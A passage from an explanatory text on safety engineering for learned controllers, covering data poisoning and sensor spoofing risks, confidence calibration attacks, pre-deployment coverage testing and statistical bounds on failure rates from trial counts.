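The running pedestrian interferes with the car only by how they behave, and doesn't try to look normal. An attacker with access to the data or the sensors could do more, because every check relies on at least some of that data or those sensors.

Poisoned training data can teach all members of an ensemble the same false pattern, so the members agree even though they are wrong. If the calibration data come from the same source, the model's errors also look small on those data. Engineers can reduce this risk by controlling who may change the data and by collecting calibration data separately. Before installing a retrained model, they can also compare its predictions with the previous model's and with known physics on a fixed set of cases.

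The planner, the filter and the fallback all rely on the sensor readings being correct, so a false reading affects all three. If the reactor is at 2.7 degrees but the sensor shows 2.4, the fallback appears able to hold the temperature when it cannot. Comparing predictions with measurements can expose a sudden false jump, but a slow drift is harder to tell from ordinary model error. A second, independent sensor helps, especially if it is dedicated to the fallback.

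An attack can also corrupt a model's confidence estimates while leaving its predictions accurate. In an ensemble, the spread of the predictions can shrink while their average stays the same. An accuracy test would not detect this, but the safety margins would be too narrow and doubtful plans would pass the uncertainty limits. If the spread grows instead, the controller keeps switching to its fallback and the plant loses output. Engineers should therefore test coverage as well as accuracy after every change to the model. A minimum safety margin and fixed limits that do not depend on the model's confidence restrict the damage if these tests miss an attack.

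### Testing before use

Coverage on recorded data is weak evidence of coverage on the plans an optimiser will choose, so engineers need to measure it on plans the controller has executed. This is straightforward for the first step of each plan. Later steps are harder because replanning replaces the remaining actions, and the old forecast no longer describes what the system does. Engineers can run some plans to the end without replanning, in a simulator or where an error would do no harm, and compare the forecast for every step with the outcome.

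Engineers should measure coverage separately for steps close to a limit, because coverage can be good overall but poor there. They should also test the fallback controller separately, starting it from the most difficult states in which it might have to take over.

Even a perfect test record leaves some risk. If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

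$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Contreras and colleagues ran 20 simulations without a collision. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the collision rate is then 15% by the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of trials, and 13.9% by the exact formula. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

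The trials have to be independent and resemble actual use. A thousand consecutive steps of one run don't count as a thousand independent trials, and repeating the same few pedestrian recordings adds little information. If engineers retrain the model or change a threshold, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different controller.
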